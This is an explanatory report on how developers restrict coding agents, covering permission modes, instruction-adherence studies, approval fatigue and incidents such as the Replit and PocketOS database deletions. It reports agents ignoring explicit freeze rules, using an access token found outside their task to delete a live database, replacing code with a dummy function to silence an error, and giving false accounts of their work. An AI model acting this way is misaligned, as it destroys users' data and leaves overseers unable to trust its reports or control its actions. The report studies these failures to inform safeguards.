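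Roel's remedy is a small script that runs before each edit and rejects any change to a file in the migrations folder. The script tells the agent why and gives it the command for creating a new migration. That command still works, so the agent can add to the history but not rewrite it. The block is slightly too broad, because it also stops the agent from editing a migration it created a minute ago that has not run anywhere. To allow those edits, the script would have to check which migrations have run. For most teams, the simpler rule is probably worth the inconvenience.

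### What tools protect by default

Products come with some limits already in place. Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, gives a full list of the files and folders that the tool protects. Sessions in a terminal now normally start in auto mode, in which the agent edits ordinary project files without asking. A second model, called the classifier, reviews riskier actions. Changes to protected files also go to the classifier, even if the user's own settings allow them. The list includes:

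- Git's folder and settings, such as `.git` and `.gitconfig`
- files of commands that run when a terminal opens, such as `.bashrc` and `.zshrc`
- settings for editors, package managers and build tools, such as `.vscode`, `.npmrc` and `.cargo`
- settings for checks that run automatically before a commit, such as `.husky` and `.pre-commit-config.yaml`
- Claude Code's own settings, such as the `.claude` folder and `.mcp.json`

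Other programs act on many of these files without anyone opening them, and some of the files control what the agent may do. The list barely overlaps with the one practitioners recommend. It omits migrations, lock files, tests, continuous-integration workflows and `.env`. It also omits a CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder, although OWASP advises requiring approval before an agent changes its own instructions.

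Claude Code protects some of those artifacts at a later stage. In auto mode, its classifier by default blocks running migrations on production systems, disabling continuous-integration checks, removing tests that guard security features, and committing workflow changes that would send a secret somewhere new. An agent can therefore rewrite an old migration without a prompt but should not be able to run one in production. This protects the live system from a direct mistake, but it wouldn't catch the error in the `Users` example, which reaches production through an ordinary release.

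The classifier also takes account of limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". Anthropic warns that such a limit can disappear when the tool shortens a long conversation to save space, and recommends a deny rule for anyone who wants a "hard guarantee".

Vendors also publish warnings about unsuitable uses. Anthropic says that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. In 2025, Microsoft introduced the COPILOT function in Excel, which lets users send a request to a language model from a spreadsheet cell. At launch, the company told users to use ordinary formulas for any task that needed accuracy or reproducibility, and to avoid the function for financial reporting, legal documents and other high-stakes work. Because this limit depends on the use, it can apply to only part of a file. A user might use the function to sort customer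 comments by topic, but not to calculate the quarterly totals in the next column.

### How often agents follow written instructions

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) is the most systematic test of whether agents follow instruction files. McMillan gave Claude Code a deliberately trivial rule, which was to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the file's length, the instruction's position, the number of files and whether another file contradicted the instruction. The comment never appeared in sessions without the instruction, so its presence was a reliable sign of compliance.

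In the main comparisons, the agent complied in about 60–68% of functions, and none of the four variations made a detectable difference. These results don't clearly support the common advice to keep instruction files short or put important rules at the top, at least for files of 25 to 500 lines. Compliance varied much more by task. It was 84% when the agent built a simple button, 71% when it built a dashboard and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Only the sidebar task consisted mainly of changing existing code, which is when most no-go rules matter, but one task is too few to establish a pattern.

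Compliance also fell during a session. With each additional function, the odds of compliance fell by 5.6% on average, so a 70% chance would drop to about 57% after ten more functions. McMillan had not planned to test for this trend and found it while analysing the data. Its shape varied considerably between tasks. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Opus 4.7, tested in fewer sessions and with a later version of Claude Code, complied in about 82% of the functions it wrote.

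These results don't mean that agents break a third of no-go rules. McMillan's instruction required agents to do something in every function, whereas an agent can obey "never edit old migrations" simply by having no reason to open them. In tests of newer agents, Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found that attempts to cross a boundary were rare (5 in 90 steps) and concluded that the rules file acted as advice. Even so, breaking one no-go rule can do far more harm than leaving out a comment.

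According to *ContextCov* (2026), agents break written rules either because the model overlooks them or because it prioritizes finishing the task or following the habits of the surrounding code. Prioritizing the task seems the more serious problem for a no-go rule, because the pressure to break the rule is strongest when the protected file blocks the task, as a failing test does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects user reports of agents weakening tests and editing infrastructure files despite written rules.

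Agents can also follow an instruction file too closely. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI on projects whose instructions no longer matched the code. Claude Code's choices agreed with the existing code only 7.5% of the time, and Codex CLI's 0.8%. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence raised agreement with the existing code to 91.4% across the two agents, and Codex CLI stopped rewriting it.

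## How limits change with experience

A developer might ban an agent from a file after it breaks that file, copy the ban from a colleague or a template, or start with strict limits and relax them as the agent does well. Copying is probably common, since many of the Cursor instruction files in Sun and colleagues' study appeared almost as soon as their projects did, before an agent had much chance to fail. It is harder to establish how often people learn limits from failures or drop them after successes.

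Most of the evidence compares new users with experienced ones, which can mislead. Suppose that among 100 new users of an agent, 20 let it act without asking and 80 approve every action. If 50 of the cautious users then stop using it, the share who let it act without asking rises from 20% to 40%, even though nobody has changed their habits. Only a study that follows the same people over time can rule this out, and few such studies exist.

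### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

The largest usage records come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, including sessions in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

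The two figures can rise together because users can stop an edit either by refusing to approve it or by interrupting it once it has started. A new user who sees a request to edit the production configuration can refuse it, so there is no need to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned off approval requests has to notice the edit as it happens and press stop. Anthropic interprets the figures as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

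Watching an AI's edits works well for ordinary code because the user can quickly undo a bad one. It works much less well for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting rows from a live database, because the rows may be gone before the user reacts. A developer who adopts this habit for code may therefore unintentionally weaken a limit on something more fragile.

Experienced users interrupt a larger share of turns than beginners, but this doesn't prove they are as careful. They still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. If their turns contain more than about twice as many actions as beginners' turns, they interrupt less per action. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with preventing damage. In a sample of 500,000, about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

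The figures also do not show that individuals changed. Anthropic grouped sessions by how much each user had used the tool, and included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February, someone would have needed about five a day, so the most experienced group consists of unusually heavy users. Anthropic adds that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have been changing a setting they never liked.

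Users also loosen limits one rule at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A developer who only wanted to stop approving test scripts may also have allowed a script that rewrites the production configuration.

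In other cases, a company loosens the limit for its users. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Garner Health, a customer, set it as the default for all 550 of its employees. Later figures on automatic approval will therefore reflect company decisions as well as users' growing confidence.

### When approval becomes a habit

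A limit can also stop working while it is still in place. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests to act, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A high approval rate makes sense if nearly all the requests are harmless, so the company also tested whether people notice a harmful one.

A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, swapped the text of one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests.

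Anthropic published the experiment to justify removing these requests. The testers also risked little because the code wasn't theirs, which probably lowered the overall refusal rate. That doesn't explain the drop during a session as easily, since the code wasn't theirs at the start either. But each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the drop comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have worked differently from the rest.

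Hearing about failures doesn't seem to make people more attentive either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness, since developers who approve carelessly may run into more incidents. But if hearing about problems reliably made people more cautious, one would expect the opposite result.

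The same survey offers some evidence that people learn limits from failure. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked, 59% wanted it to check with them before departing from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. Wu and colleagues found no such link for people who had stopped a risky command. Yet 65% of respondents wanted a check before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, while only 35% had stepped in because an agent was about to modify a file it shouldn't touch. Some of those who wanted this check probably hadn't experienced a failure themselves, but set the limit because of the stakes or because someone told them to.

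Other comparisons suggest that confidence grows with use. In the Microsoft survey, developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that heavier users were more willing to take risks and more inclined to trust the agent over themselves, but just as worried as lighter users about relying on it too much. Greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, though. In the coding sessions of *From Preventive to Reactive*, experience did not reliably predict who would do well, and the two developers who caught unstated security problems had entered the profession at different stages of AI adoption.

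### Experiments on trust after an error

The best-known evidence that people learn to avoid a machine after seeing its mistakes predates language models. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked in their class. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

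Where participants saw both sets of forecasts, the model missed by an average of 23 percentile points and the participants by 27. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing them lowered average confidence in the model from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. People who saw only their own mistakes had slightly less confidence in themselves, 2.47 against 2.70, but that difference could be due to chance.

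Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both the model's forecasts and human ones saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. The same was true in two studies about airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It was also true when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

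This result fits the idea of a quarantine learned from failure, but it doesn't show that such a quarantine lasts. Participants made their choice minutes after seeing the errors, in the same session. They also had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, whereas a developer can correct an agent's work. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments found too much trust in some circumstances and too little in others. It says that how trust adjusts over repeated, natural conversations is an open question.

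In a well-known experiment on AI's uneven competence, people trusted the model too much. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. The researchers also designed a business case that the model would probably get wrong, because a spreadsheet pointed to one answer and interview notes revealed the flaw in it. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve that case correctly than those without it.

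GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve that case. But a consultant who has watched a model do well on a dozen tasks still knows little about how it will do on a thirteenth that only looks similar. Likewise, an agent's record on functions is weak evidence of how it will handle a migration.

### Studies that follow the same people

More recently, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people see a language model's errors first-hand. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, they followed 71 computer science students through a lecture on GitHub Copilot and a 10-day project in which the students used Copilot to add a feature to a large program. After the lecture, 49% said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, 39% reported a further rise and 37% reported a fall.

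Over half of those who lost trust mentioned wrong code, much as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. But average trust didn't collapse. Students agreed more strongly after the project than before it that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's, even though many had also concluded that a competent programmer needed to do some parts by hand. Some had found that Copilot could not locate the right place in the program to make the change. Errors apparently taught many students where to step in without putting them off the tool altogether, but the course required them to use Copilot, so they could not have abandoned it.

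For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed working engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. The share whose main concern about AI was maintainability, meaning how easy the code would be to change later, rose from 3% to 19%. Among those who answered twice, no other concern changed significantly in ranking. Their time also shifted somewhat from creating code to checking it.

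People discover poor maintainability only after working with code for a while, so the result may show engineers learning from problems that were slow to appear. However, 82% of the 95 respondents had changed their combination of tools between the surveys, so they may have been reacting to different software as much as to longer experience.

No published study appears to have followed the same people over time and recorded which types of file or text they closed or opened to AI. Wu and colleagues come closest to covering types of file, with separate questions about secrets and production configuration, but they asked only once. Vella and Blincoe asked twice, but about tasks and general concerns rather than types of file. A better study would log developers' permission settings file by file, along with the agent's failures and each change of model. It could show whether developers tend to ban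 the agent from a type of file after it fails there, and whether any of them lift the ban after a model upgrade.

### Limits that outlast their cause

Until someone runs that study, the idea that failures produce lasting limits is a reasonable inference, because a ban cuts off the evidence that could overturn it. If a developer bans an agent from editing the lock file after it garbles one, a new model a year later could handle the file correctly, but the developer would never see it do so. Meanwhile, the agent builds up a good record on everything else, so the developer may approve more and more of its other edits automatically while keeping the old ban. Usage figures for whole sessions would show the developer's growing confidence but not the ban.

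Written rules are especially likely to stay in place, since nobody has to renew them. Developers left most of the instruction files in Sun and colleagues' study unchanged, although they may have abandoned some of those projects. An old rule may still be worth keeping if a mistake would do serious damage.

Luck could also lead similar people to set different limits. If an agent makes an error in 2% of edits, about a third of developers will see at least one error in their first 20 edits. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities accounted for 2.1%. Luck might explain a little of this pattern, and temperament and employers' rules could also contribute.

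A run of successes can mislead people in the other direction, into thinking a limit is unnecessary. In the earlier example of a production configuration, uncaught mistakes in 1% of edits were enough to make delegation a loss on average. At that rate, a developer would still have about a 37% chance of delegating 100 edits without an uncaught mistake.

In that example, the rate of uncaught mistakes would have to be 0.25% or lower for AI editing to break even. Showing this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 1,200 edits in a row without an uncaught mistake. Few people change a production configuration that often, and an edit with an unnoticed error looks successful until the error is discovered.

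## Incident reports from software: configuration, databases and files

One developer rarely makes enough risky edits to learn how often an agent gets them wrong, but other people's accidents provide more evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the first systematic study of such accidents, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 tools. Of these reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a flaw without showing that it had hurt anyone. The study excluded duplicates and any case in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

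### What the agents damaged

The researchers assessed the damage in the 207 confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks. The percentages leave out reports that lacked the relevant detail.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Did the harm reach beyond the project? | Yes 42% (system files 15%, personal files 14%, secrets 13%) |
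| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover the data? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion, and it can be harder to spot because the file is still there under the same name. In one report, an agent couldn't get a user's code to deploy, so it replaced the code with a dummy function. This removed the error message but also erased the user's work.

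In more than two-thirds of the cases with a known reaction, the agent gave no sign that anything was wrong, which matters to anyone who relies on an agent to flag its own mistakes. The researchers describe the 11% as lying. In one of those cases, an agent reported fixing 15 out of 15 bugs when it had made the document worse. A false report misleads the user, but it doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

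In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user permanently lost some or all of the data. Programmers can usually restore old code from Git, but Git only has the versions they saved to it. It also skips any file listed in `.gitignore`. Careful developers list `.env` there to keep passwords out of the project's history, so they can't use Git to undo a bad edit to that file. One agent, in a tool called Cline, overwrote an entire `.env` file with a single setting and destroyed all the credentials in it.

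### What goes unreported

The collection can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counted the edits that went well. The tools have millions of users, so 158 confirmed incidents in about two years could mean that accidents are rare or that few people report them. The counts can't rank the tools either. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each one and where they complain. About 71% of the reports came from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report software problems.

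The collection is also more likely to include dramatic accidents than quiet ones. Suppose agents delete 100 files and put a wrong value in another 100, and each mistake does the same harm. If users report half of the deletions but only 2% of the wrong values, the collection will contain 50 deletions and two wrong values, so deletions will make up 96% of the reports but only half of the harm.

For the same reason, the share of users who noticed the harm at once is probably too high. People can't report an error they haven't noticed, and the cases in which the victim never noticed came from security researchers. This method would therefore miss silent errors in configuration. The share of permanent losses may also be too high, since a user who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to write about it.

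People sometimes disagree about whether AI was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an accident in October 2026 that destroyed a finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show. Unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it, but TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Both accounts could be partly true, since a person presumably gave the agent its access. The programme's director said a failed backup system made the loss permanent.

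### How the models failed

The researchers also looked for causes across all 290 reports and found that the model was at least partly the cause in 168. Some reports had several causes, so the counts overlap.

In 76 reports, the model pursued the wrong goal. One user asked an agent to reorganise a folder and archive whatever it couldn't categorise, but the agent deleted years of teaching materials.

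In 50 reports, the model understood the task but did far more than the user wanted, an extreme form of over-editing. For example, a user asked Copilot to delete the files it had created, and Copilot deleted all of the project's code.

In another 27 cases, the model chose a reasonable action but carried it out badly. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`. On the command line, that symbol also stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

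Models failed to follow the user's instructions in 56 reports. In 38 of these, the model had the instruction but ignored it. One agent permanently deleted three days of work using a command that was banned in writing. It later explained that it concentrates on the problem and doesn't consult the rules.

In 28 reports, the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a session gets too long, the tool replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. For example, a developer might tell an agent never to touch the customer table, then spend three hours working with it to fix login tests. The summary might record which tests still fail but leave out the rule, and then even a model that follows instructions perfectly could break it. Better summaries might help, as would the deny rules that Anthropic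 recommends for this problem.

Few of these failures depend on the type of file. An agent that deletes what it should have archived could do so with code, photographs or configuration. The reports therefore lend some support to the idea that the same mistake does more harm in some places than in others, as the best-documented cases also suggest. There is little support in them for the idea that people protect configuration because models are especially bad at editing it.

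### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building and hosting software with AI, deleted the live database of an app that SaaStr was building. SaaStr is a community for people in the online software business, founded by Jason Lemkin. By SaaStr's account, it had spent nine days and more than 100 hours "vibe coding" the app, which means building software by describing it to an AI. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

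Lemkin had explicitly told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the software, and had repeated this in eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the instruction was only text that the model was supposed to follow. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted to acting without authorisation. The agent also falsely claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible, but SaaStr got its data back.

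SaaStr hadn't realised that the test and live versions of its app used the same database. Developers normally give each version its own database so that a mistake during testing damages only made-up data. If Replit had done this, the agent would probably have destroyed nothing of value, even if it ignored all eleven warnings.

Replit made that change itself. Within 72 hours, its chief executive announced that apps would automatically get separate development and live databases, and that the agent would work only with the development one by default. Replit also promised one-click restoration and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. It now advises companies never to give agents direct access to live data without explicit, temporary permission.

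SaaStr kept building software this way. *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production* describes three apps that SaaStr built with such tools and put into production, where thousands of people use them daily. The agent could still write code, but its access to other systems remained restricted.

### The PocketOS deletion

A similar accident in April 2026 involved a much more capable model. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage unit that holds a database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote a first-hand account about 30 hours after the deletion, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our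 Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent had no credentials for that, so it searched for some. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses with the hosting company Railway. The agent used it to send Railway a request to delete the volume. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and Railway deleted it in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The regular backups seemed to vanish too. The most recent one Crane could find was three months old.

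The project had safety rules, but it isn't clear that any of them covered this action. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. It had sent a web request to Railway, not a Git command, although it described the deletion as far worse than anything the rule mentioned. Crane treats this reply as a confession, but a model's explanation of its behaviour is new text written afterwards, so it may not describe what led to the deletion.

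A ban on editing the project's files wouldn't have helped either, because the agent deleted the database without editing any of them. A ban on reading the file that contained the token could have helped, if it had stopped the agent. But people mostly reserve such bans for files they know contain secrets, and nobody thought this one was dangerous.

The damage was obvious almost immediately, and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental companies to collect cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware (2026).

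Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's in some respects. Crane wrote that every Railway token has complete power over an account. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Railway also kept separate offsite backups, and the deletion had made the ordinary ones look unavailable. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token could do far more than its purpose required.

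Crane's post demands that vendors require confirmations an agent can't complete by itself, limit tokens to particular operations, and store backups away from the original data. It describes no new limits on the company's own agents. Railway already allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, and it now allows the same for deletions requested by a program. This makes mistaken deletions easier to undo but no less likely, and it also protects against human mistakes.

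### A replaced infrastructure file

In the third case, the destructive command worked as intended, and the problem was the file it relied on. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in the newsletter alexeyondata. He manages servers with Terraform, which creates and removes cloud equipment according to written instructions. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the equipment it controls, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

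On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website. The agent advised keeping it separate from the course platform, but he put both under the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating it all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

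While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. When the agent unpacked the folder, the old state file replaced the current one, and Grigorev didn't notice. The list of equipment to delete now included the real course platform. The agent then suggested `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This sounded sensible to him, so he let it run.

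The old state file was valid, so a format check would have found no errors. Replacing the file did no damage until the agent ran an ordinary command that used it. Someone reviewing that command would have needed to know which state file was in place and what it listed.

Grigorev discovered the damage when he visited the course platform and found it down. The database was gone, along with its automatic backups and two and a half years of students' work. Amazon, the cloud provider, found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

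Apparently no written rule prohibited any of this. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, adds that he had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, and attributes the accident to decisions that were each reasonable on their own. Since then, he has not let the agent run Terraform commands or write files when he works with Terraform. He reviews every plan and runs every command himself.

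Grigorev clearly learned this limit from a failure, and it covers the type of work that went wrong. He also reduced the damage another failure could do by protecting the database against deletion, storing backups outside Terraform's control and setting up a nightly test that restores a copy. If he imposed the ban only because he feared harm, he may eventually relax it because of those protections. But he wrote the account within two weeks of the accident, and said then that the new safeguards were staying.

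### Failures of access and failures of editing

The Replit and PocketOS accidents were mainly access failures, because each agent could reach live data that its task didn't require. In an editing failure, an agent changes something it was supposed to change but gets the content wrong. Grigorev's accident involved both, since the agent put the wrong file in place and could also destroy live equipment.

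Editing failures receive less attention, but the collection of 290 reports includes several that involve configuration. In the table below, a change that an agent made against an explicit rule counts as a failure of access, because nothing stopped the agent from reaching the file. The labels are a rough judgement.

| What the agent did | Main failure |
|---|---|
| Put wrong web addresses in production configuration files | Editing |
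| Replaced a whole `.env` file with one setting | Editing |
| Corrupted a settings file while installing an add-on, then deleted it, losing server settings and access tokens | Editing |
| Wrote faulty patterns in a permissions file, which crashed the code editor | Editing |
| Repeatedly changed infrastructure files despite more than 30 pages of rules and a requirement to ask first | Access |
| Wrote a database migration by hand and applied it without permission | Access |

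The web addresses are the closest example here of the silent errors that make production configuration fragile. They contained Cyrillic letters, which computers translate into a code of ordinary Latin characters called Punycode. The Russian word "пример", for instance, becomes `xn--e1afmkfd`. The agent wrote incorrect codes, and one of them was the address of somebody else's website. Most reviewers couldn't spot such a mistake by reading, because the correct code looks just as meaningless. A short program could catch it by translating each code back into Cyrillic and comparing it with the intended name.

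By contrast, the faulty permissions file crashed the editor, so the developer had a nuisance to fix but knew about it. Two bad configuration edits can therefore carry quite different risks, even if the model is equally likely to make either one.

Separate databases, narrow tokens and delayed deletion all protect against an agent having too much access, whatever the reason for its mistake. None of them would have corrected the web addresses, because the agent was presumably supposed to write to those files. Automatic checks and careful review help with errors like that, as would a model that makes fewer of them. A developer who bans AI from editing configuration after reading about PocketOS may be solving a different problem from the one PocketOS had.

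The paper that presents the collection describes a broader approach, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. This can catch deleted files from either kind of failure, but a wrong value still gets through if the user doesn't recognise the error.

### The November 2026 outages

AI can also contribute to an outage without touching the system that fails. In the first half of November 2026, a series of failures grounded US flights and interrupted services at Microsoft, Apple and several banks. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) also lists a failure of the internal network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information. Senator Mark Warner saw no sign of a coordinated cyberattack but suggested that efforts to fix flaws found by AI might be straining computer networks (IANS, *US Senator says recent outages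 show no sign of cyberattack so far*, 2026).

AI models have become very good at finding security flaws in software. Companies have to install patches, small changes that fix known flaws, before attackers use the same kind of AI to find and exploit those flaws. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Warner's office linked badly installed patches to the NSA and bank outages. Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed some of the outages on "a deluge of patches". Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

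This explanation is plausible but unproven. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) traced a central news report to three anonymous sources and found that official explanations from the aviation regulator, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. Warner's office and Arora spoke on the record, which makes the general idea more credible, but neither gave a technical account of any particular failure. The outages may also have had different causes.

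If the explanation is right, the main problem was the number of changes. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week to test patches. With 20 patches, it can spend two hours on each. With 100, it has only 24 minutes for each, so it will probably miss more mistakes even if each patch is as good as before. In the earlier calculation, this raises only the chance that review misses an error.

The companies couldn't just wait to update, because an unpatched flaw can do great harm. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. Many of the systems are old, and Geller (2026) expects in *'What the hell is going on?'* that businesses will struggle to upgrade them as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

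It isn't clear how many of the patches AI wrote or recommended. But a rule against AI editing wouldn't have prevented an outage caused by a patch that a person wrote, approved and installed in a hurry. A company could reduce that risk by installing patches on a few machines first, or by fixing the most dangerous flaws immediately and taking more time to test the other patches.

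## Court filings, contracts and other binding text

Nobody can test a contract by running it, as they can with software, so a wrong word may go unnoticed until the parties disagree about it, perhaps years after they sign. By then, one side probably benefits from the mistake and won't agree to correct it.

### Why legal wording is fragile

Contracts and laws rely on defined terms, which are words or phrases with a fixed meaning, usually marked by capital letters. A contract might define "Business Day" as any day except weekends and public holidays. If an editor changes one "Business Day" to "working day" to avoid repetition, as they might in an essay, that clause no longer uses the definition, and the parties can argue about whether Saturday counts.

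Clauses also refer to each other by number. If someone inserts a new clause 9 and forgets to update a reference to the old clause 14, the reference points to the wrong clause, although the sentence still reads well. People also make such mistakes without AI. The printed 2023 edition of the Connecticut Practice Book, which contains the state's court rules, had an error in an internal reference, according to a notice from Roy on the state courts' website.

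Changing a verb can also change what a contract requires. "The landlord shall return the deposit within 30 days" creates a duty. If "shall" becomes "may", the landlord has permission to return the deposit but no clear duty to do so.

### O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy

In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), the First Circuit, a US federal appeals court, had to decide whether a Maine dairy company owed its delivery drivers overtime. Maine law required employers to pay one and a half times the normal rate for hours beyond 40 a week, but exempted some work with perishable food and farm produce. The list of exempt activities ended with "storing, packing for shipment or distribution of" these foods. The drivers distributed dairy products but did not pack them.

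Oakhurst read the last words as two activities, "packing for shipment" and "distribution", which would have exempted the drivers from overtime pay. The drivers read them as one activity, packing, whether for shipment or distribution. A comma after "shipment" would have settled the question in Oakhurst's favor.

Both sides had good arguments. Oakhurst pointed out that a list normally has "or" before its last item, and the only "or" in this one came before "distribution". It explained the missing comma by citing Maine's manual for drafting laws, which told drafters not to put one before the last item. The drivers replied that the exempt activities all ended in "-ing", from "canning" to "packing", while "distribution" did not, so it belonged with "shipment" as a purpose of packing. They added that the same manual warned drafters to be careful when words modify an item in a list, as "for shipment"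 modifies "packing".

After 29 pages, the judges concluded that neither the grammar nor the history of the law settled its meaning. They then applied a general rule that Maine courts read unclear wage laws in the way that best serves the laws' purpose, which here meant protecting workers' pay, and ruled for the drivers. The missing comma helped the drivers only by leaving the law unclear, so that the court had to turn to this rule.

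A related definition from 1961 was clearer because it covered work "in" packing products for shipment and "in" distributing them, which made the two activities separate. When legislators wrote the overtime exemption in 1965, they left out the second "in" and changed "distributing" to "distribution". The court did not establish why. The legislators may have meant to change the law, or they may just have wanted a tidier sentence. The drivers didn't sue until 2014.

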